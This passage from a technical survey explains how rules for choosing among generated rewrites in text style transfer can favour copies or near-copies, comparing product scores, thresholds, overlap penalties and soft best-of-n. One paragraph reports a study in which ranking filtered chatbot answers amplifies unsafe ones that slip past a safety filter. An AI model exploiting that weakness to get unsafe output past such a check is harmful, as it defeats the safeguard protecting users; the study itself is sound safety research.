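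The substitutes let fluency outweigh the other two factors. GPT-2-Large's fluency score is the product of all the token probabilities, so it falls sharply as a text gets longer, while BERTScore stays between 0 and 1. Suppose every word in the example pool has a probability of 1 in 50. The free rewrite is three words shorter than the good edit, so it is 125,000 times as probable. The other two scores can't make up for that, and the rule would return the free rewrite because it is short. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that the fluency term penalises long texts and rare words, and they also considered a version without it. In the example pool, similarity times style gives 0.86 for the good edit, 0.85 for the wrong day, 0.84 for the free rewrite, 0.54 for the small edit and 0.10 for the copy.

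The researchers tested Prompt-and-Rerank on turning positive Yelp reviews negative, with four examples in the prompt. Each model produced three candidates by beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial sentences at once. The table compares each model's top-ranked candidate with the one Prompt-and-Rerank selected, first using RoBERTa to score style and then using a classifier trained for the task.

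| Model | Choice among three | Style accuracy (%) | Reference-BLEU | Source-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Model's top choice | 63 | 13.7 | 20.3 | 65 |
| GPT-2-XL | With RoBERTa | 87 | 14.8 | 28.7 | 65 |
| GPT-2-XL | With trained classifier | 95 | 16.8 | 33.4 | 63 |
| GPT-J | Model's top choice | 81 | 25.3 | 50.5 | 107 |
| GPT-J | With RoBERTa | 87 | 23.0 | 47.7 | 80 |
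| GPT-J | With trained classifier | 95 | 25.4 | 52.4 | 87 |

With GPT-2-XL, accuracy and overlap both rose, which never happened when Reif and colleagues selected LaMDA's outputs by overlap. GPT-2-XL's top choices shared little wording with their sources, so many were probably off topic. A rule that scores both style and fidelity can reject those outputs as well as copies of the source. With GPT-J, whose top choices were already closer to their sources, selection with RoBERTa raised accuracy by six points and slightly lowered overlap.

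The 95% figures may be inflated, because the classifier that selected the outputs resembled the one that evaluated them. But reference-BLEU was also higher with the trained classifier than with RoBERTa for both models, so this resemblance probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Having only three candidates to choose from limits what any rule can do. If GPT-2-XL's candidates had each failed 37% of the time, independently, about 5% of pools would have contained no successful candidate, which happens to match the best result. For GPT-J, the same calculation gives less than 1%, yet 5% of its selected outputs still failed. Beam search tends to produce similar candidates, so GPT-J's probably often failed on the same inputs.

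A larger pool doesn't help much if the model can't write in the target style at all. In *STEER*, Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) tested Prompt-and-Rerank with GPT-2-Large on eleven styles, including Shakespeare, song lyrics and the Bible. Their score multiplies style strength, grammatical acceptability and similarity, on a scale up to 100. Prompt-and-Rerank averaged 4.4, GPT-3 with ten examples 14.7, and their own trained model 34.3. They trained their model to maximise the same product, which favours it, but that doesn't explain why Prompt-and-Rerank fell so far behind GPT-3. When the sources were informal answers from a Yahoo forum, Prompt-and-Rerank scored 32.4 for the style of English tweets and 0.3 for the Bible, presumably because GPT-2-Large wrote something like a tweet fairly often but almost never anything like scripture.

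### Later systems that combine scores

Multiplying the scores is popular in detoxification because models fail there either by leaving the toxic sentence unchanged or by refusing to write anything. *SynthDetoxM* multiplies non-toxicity by similarity to choose training examples from the outputs of several language models. An unchanged sentence scores low on non-toxicity, and a refusal scores low on similarity. Adding the scores would be more lenient. In the example pool, the copy's similarity and style scores average 0.55, more than half the maximum, even though it changes nothing.

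The relative weight of the scores is a separate choice. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles*, score a rewrite in proportion to

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \alpha_i E_i\right),$$

where each $E_i$ is a penalty and each $\alpha_i$ a weight that they tune on separate data. The penalties measure improbable text, distance from the target author's style, distance from the source's meaning, and the number of positions where the wording differs from the source. The last of these is a mild form of the overlap rule. They average the first over the tokens, which removes most of the advantage of short sentences.

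Khan and colleagues' system edits the source step by step instead of drawing a pool of complete rewrites. At each step it hides two tokens and another model fills them in. The number of steps is 80 times the length of the text, and the system returns the best-scoring version it passed through. Khan and colleagues also tried barring edits to nouns, which improved the results. Such a ban would prevent the change from Friday to Monday, whatever the weights.

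Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorMix*, use the geometric mean of a style score and the Mutual Implication Score, the entailment-based measure of meaning, as a training reward. They report that both parts are necessary. The reward has no fluency term, so a repetitive output could receive a higher reward than a fluent one with the same style score. In one of the paper's examples, the source is a line of dialogue that ends "I want to tell you all." An older system's output contains "tell you all" five times in one sentence, yet its Mutual Implication Score is 0.800, higher than the 0.768 for a fluent rewrite by GPT-5.1.

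The repetitive sentence came from *TinyStyler* (2024), a small model that can also rerank its outputs. The paper used one set of style embeddings to select outputs and another to evaluate them, to avoid metric interference. Thillainathan and colleagues likewise added style and meaning measures that they had not used in training.

### Style as a condition

A rule can also treat style as a requirement instead of trading it against overlap. It discards every candidate whose style probability $q(y)$ is below a threshold $b$, then returns the closest of the rest:

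$$\hat{y}=\underset{y\in C(x),\;q(y)\ge b}{\arg\max}\;\mathrm{BLEU}(y,x).$$

The pool may contain no candidate that passes. If each candidate passes with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of sixteen passes is $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%. Raising that to 95% would take 29 candidates. When none passes, the system could return nothing, sample again or choose the candidate with the highest style probability. The detoxification system in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025) rewrites any output with a toxicity probability above 0.5 again. Each round starts from the last output, so repeated rewriting may move the text further from the source.

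The condition depends on the classifier's accuracy. In the copy baselines from Liu and Koehn, the formality classifier accepted 14.9% of unchanged informal sentences, some of which may have been fairly formal already. If the pool contains a copy of an accepted sentence, the rule returns it. But the classifier classifies identical text the same way every time, so drawing more copies doesn't make a copy more likely to pass. With that classifier, copies could make up at most about 15% of the results on formality and 1% on Shakespearean English, however large the pool.

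The classifier in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* did better on the same formality data, accepting 6% to 7% of unchanged informal sentences. But it also rejected 6% to 8% of human-written formal versions, and 15% to 17% of human rewrites when the task was to make text informal, so a strict filter also discards some good rewrites.

Near-copies are riskier than exact copies because each small variation gets its own style score, and one of them may pass. In the example pool, the small edit passes a threshold of 0.5 and is then selected because it overlaps more with the source than any better rewrite does. Raising the threshold to 0.8 excludes it, and the rule returns the good edit.

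Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied this kind of rule in a different setting, where a safety model filters a chatbot's answers and a reward model ranks the ones that pass. They distinguish contamination, meaning the unsafe answers that pass the filter, from the effect of ranking, which can amplify it. In their simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model made much larger errors on the unsafe ones. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from about 2% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the accepted answers kept that share close to its starting level.

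The result was less extreme in the experiment with real language models. The researchers took 714 prompts from tests of harmful behaviour and sampled 256 answers to each. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of selected answers that passed the filter but were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. When they replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter's decisions were the same, so the difference came from the ranking.

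Ranking by overlap is close to the worst case in this theory. An accepted copy outranks every successful rewrite, so a larger pool can only make selecting a copy more likely. Ranking the accepted candidates by similarity multiplied by style probability would avoid some of this problem, because a near-copy that barely passes the style check would have its score lowered by its low style probability.

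Product scores can have the same problem. The detoxification system in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) generates 180 candidates for each Tatar sentence and chooses one by a combination of neutrality and similarity to the source, because single outputs often removed too little toxicity or changed the meaning. If 1% of samples were offensive rewrites that the classifier missed, 84% of 180-candidate pools would contain at least one. Such a rewrite would also score well on similarity if it had changed very little.

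### Penalising overlap

Researchers who work on paraphrasing have long treated overlap with the source as a fault. A paraphrase has no target style, so one that repeats its source is useless. In 2012 Sun and Zhou proposed iBLEU, which rewards overlap with a human reference $r$ and penalises overlap with the source $x$:

$$\mathrm{iBLEU}=\alpha\,\mathrm{BLEU}(y,r)-(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{BLEU}(y,x).$$

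*Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* (2021) uses it with $\alpha=0.7$, after finding that some systems had high BLEU scores only because they were "parroting" the input.

The overlap rule's gain in reference-BLEU nearly disappears when LaMDA's outputs are scored with iBLEU. With the scores Suzgun and colleagues recalculated, choosing the output closest to the source from sixteen candidates changes iBLEU from 0.95 to 0.33 with the augmented prompt and from 1.33 to 1.75 with the five-shot prompt.

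One drawback of iBLEU as a selection rule is that it needs a reference. One solution is to replace the reference term with a neural measure of similarity to the source. The paraphrasing paper *SMCLM* (2025) evaluates outputs with measures of this kind, which reward similar meaning and penalise similar wording. A simple version for the example pool is 0.7 times similarity minus 0.3 times source-BLEU, with BLEU rescaled to between 0 and 1. The table gives the order under this rule and the others.

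| Candidate | Overlap alone | Similarity × style | Style at least 0.5, then overlap | Style at least 0.8, then overlap | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 5 | rejected | rejected | 5 |
| Small edit | 2 | 4 | 1 | rejected | 4 |
| Good edit | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong day | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Free rewrite | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The penalty exactly reverses the overlap rule's ranking. It ranks the candidate with the wrong day above the good edit because changing "friday" to "monday" lowers the overlap by 26 points but the similarity by only 0.02, so the error counts as variety. No value of $\alpha$ puts the good edit first, because the good edit beats the small edit only when $\alpha$ is below 0.84 and beats the wrong-day candidate only when $\alpha$ is above 0.93.

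The product ranks the good edit first, but only narrowly. The candidate with the wrong day would have won if the classifier had given it a style probability of 0.93 instead of 0.90. Replacing the similarity score with an entailment measure should prevent this, since a request for Friday and a request for Monday don't imply each other.

Some paraphrasing systems penalize overlap with the source during generation, which changes the candidates. *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020) lowers the log-probability of any word that would complete an n-gram from the source, for n from 1 to 4. The penalty is $\alpha n^\beta$, so with a positive $\beta$ it grows as the copied run gets longer. When the source is short or simple, *Paraphrasing via Ranking Many Candidates* (2021) doesn't let the output share more than two consecutive words with it. In style transfer, a ban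 like that would exclude most good formal rewrites, because they have to keep names, dates and set phrases.

A cap on overlap suits style transfer better, because it rejects near-copies without changing the other candidates' scores. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) used one to prepare training data for detoxification, discarding pairs whose character overlap was 0.90 or more. Overlap here is the number of five-character sequences the two texts share, divided by the number that occur in either. In the example pool, this cap would remove the copy but keep the small edit, whose overlap is 0.86.

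### Weaker selection

Another approach keeps the imperfect score but relies on it less, most simply by using fewer candidates. Drawing two of the five example candidates at random and keeping the closer one would return the copy 40% of the time and the small edit 30% of the time. That is better than always getting the copy, but a single random draw would return the copy or the small edit only 40% of the time, compared with 70% here.

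Soft best-of-n sampling keeps the whole pool and makes the choice partly random. As defined in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it picks candidate $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$\Pr(i)=\frac{e^{s_i/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j/t}}.$$

The temperature $t$ works like the one used in sampling tokens. Near zero, the rule almost always picks the highest score, and at very high values every candidate is equally likely. (The paper writes the temperature as λ, while Khalaf and colleagues use λ for its inverse, so their settings run in opposite directions.)

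With source-BLEU on a 0-to-1 scale and a temperature of 0.2, the rule would return the copy 49% of the time, the small edit 32%, the good edit 14%, the wrong day 4% and the free rewrite 1%. No temperature makes the good edit more likely than the copy, because the copy has a higher score and a higher score always means a higher probability.

Soft selection is more useful for limiting how far a large pool can amplify a rare fault. Suppose that 5% of a model's outputs are copies and all the others have a source-BLEU of 20. As the pool grows, ordinary best-of-n returns a copy almost every time. With soft selection at a temperature of 0.5, the share of copies levels off at 21%, which is still four times the rate without selection. It levels off because, as the same paper shows, soft selection approaches a fixed distribution as $n$ grows, in which each output's original probability is multiplied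 by $e^{s/t}$ and then rescaled. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from that distribution is at most $\sinh^2(1/2t)/n$, or 0.09 nats for sixteen candidates at this temperature.

Weaker selection also loses some of the benefit when the score is good. Wachi and colleagues tested a method that limits how strongly the reward model can favor a few accepted answers. With the Skywork reward model and 256 candidates, 8.7% of the method's choices were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection.

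How much to weaken the selection depends on how the score relates to true quality, so that relationship has to be measured. HedgeTune, the algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, does this in three steps.

1. Collect a set of outputs that have both a metric score and a true quality score.
2. Convert the metric scores to ranks $u$ between 0 and 1, and find the quality $q(u)$ at each rank.
3. Find the number of candidates at which expected quality stops rising, by solving

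$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

In the earlier example with 5% copies, the solution is 3.9, which rounds to four candidates. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune searches for the temperature at which rank and true quality no longer vary together among the selected outputs.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 summaries of one text. They made the metric equal to the true score except among the top-ranked outputs, where higher metric scores meant lower quality. Word overlap would behave roughly this way if higher overlap meant better outputs until the top-ranked ones were mostly near-copies of the source. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, a tuned temperature raised expected quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, starting at around fifty candidates.

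HedgeTune needs true scores only once, and the researchers suggest getting them from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. For style transfer, a few hundred human ratings of candidates might be enough. The search also assumes that expected quality has a single peak, which the researchers' theorem doesn't guarantee in every case. A harder problem is that "true quality" has to be one number, so someone must first decide how much weight to give fidelity relative to style.

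### Reporting a curve instead of one number

Users of style transfer won't all weigh style and fidelity the same way. A lawyer may want almost every word kept, while a novelist may care much more about the style. Researchers can leave the choice to users by reporting style and fidelity at several settings of a selection rule, which gives a trade-off curve.

Varying the style threshold traces such a curve in the example pool. As the threshold rises from 0 to 0.99, the rule returns the copy, then the small edit, the good edit and finally the free rewrite. It never returns the candidate with the wrong day, because the good edit has the same style probability and more overlap. A weighted product moves through the same four candidates as the weight on style increases. With equal weights on the logarithms of similarity and style, it returns the good edit, but it switches to the free rewrite once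 style has more than about 56% of the weight. Reporting only the equal-weight result would not show how close that switch is.

Averages can even hide the failure of every output. Suppose half of a system's outputs are perfect copies with no change of style, and the other half are in the right style but on the wrong subject. Average style and average similarity are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25. The detoxification competition that the ylmmcl team entered multiplies the scores for each sentence before averaging, which would give this system a score of 0.

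On a chart of several systems, the ones worth considering are those that no other system beats on both style and fidelity, which together form the Pareto frontier. The register-analysis study draws these charts for several tasks in which a model rewrites a text to match a sample. It compares a one-line prompt, an older method called STYLL, and two prompts that ask the model to analyse the sample's register, meaning the way its language suits its situation. The contrastive register prompt also asks the model to compare the sample with the source. Each cell in the table gives style accuracy, then the Mutual Implication Score, for formality on texts about entertainment and music.

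| Method | Informal to formal | Formal to informal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 6.4%, 0.868 | 2.4%, 0.802 |
| One-line prompt | 47.6%, 0.378 | 86.9%, 0.359 |
| STYLL | 55.4%, 0.280 | 53.3%, 0.279 |
| Register prompt | 34.7%, 0.580 | 70.7%, 0.538 |
| Contrastive register prompt | 88.6%, 0.554 | 48.2%, 0.535 |
| Human rewrite | 92.1%, 0.877 | 83.0%, 0.787 |

For making text formal, both register prompts are on the frontier of the automatic methods. But the plain prompt scores only 0.026 higher than the contrastive prompt on meaning and 54 points lower on accuracy, so few people would choose it. For making text informal, the plain prompt beats the contrastive prompt on both measures. A single combined score for formality would have hidden this reversal.

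Being on the frontier does not by itself make a method good. In the study's own charts, which measure style by closeness to the sample's linguistic features, the unchanged copy is always on the frontier because nothing preserves meaning better. The one-line prompt is often there too because it copied content from the style sample into the rewrite, which made the result look closer to the sample's style. The two axes don't show this copying. On one set of Reddit posts, the prompt's output had a word overlap with the sample of 0.343, about three times that of either register prompt.

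The copy baseline is still useful for comparison, because a selection rule should do better than returning some sentences unchanged at random, which also increases overlap. For the same loss of style accuracy, the overlap rule kept considerably more of the source wording than random copying would have. With the five-shot prompt, the rule lowered LaMDA's accuracy by 15 points and raised source-BLEU to 48.3. If about 3% of copies pass the classifier, leaving one sentence in six unchanged would lower accuracy by the same amount but raise source-BLEU to only about 30. With the augmented prompt, source-BLEU was 45.1 under the overlap rule and would be roughly 35 under random copying.
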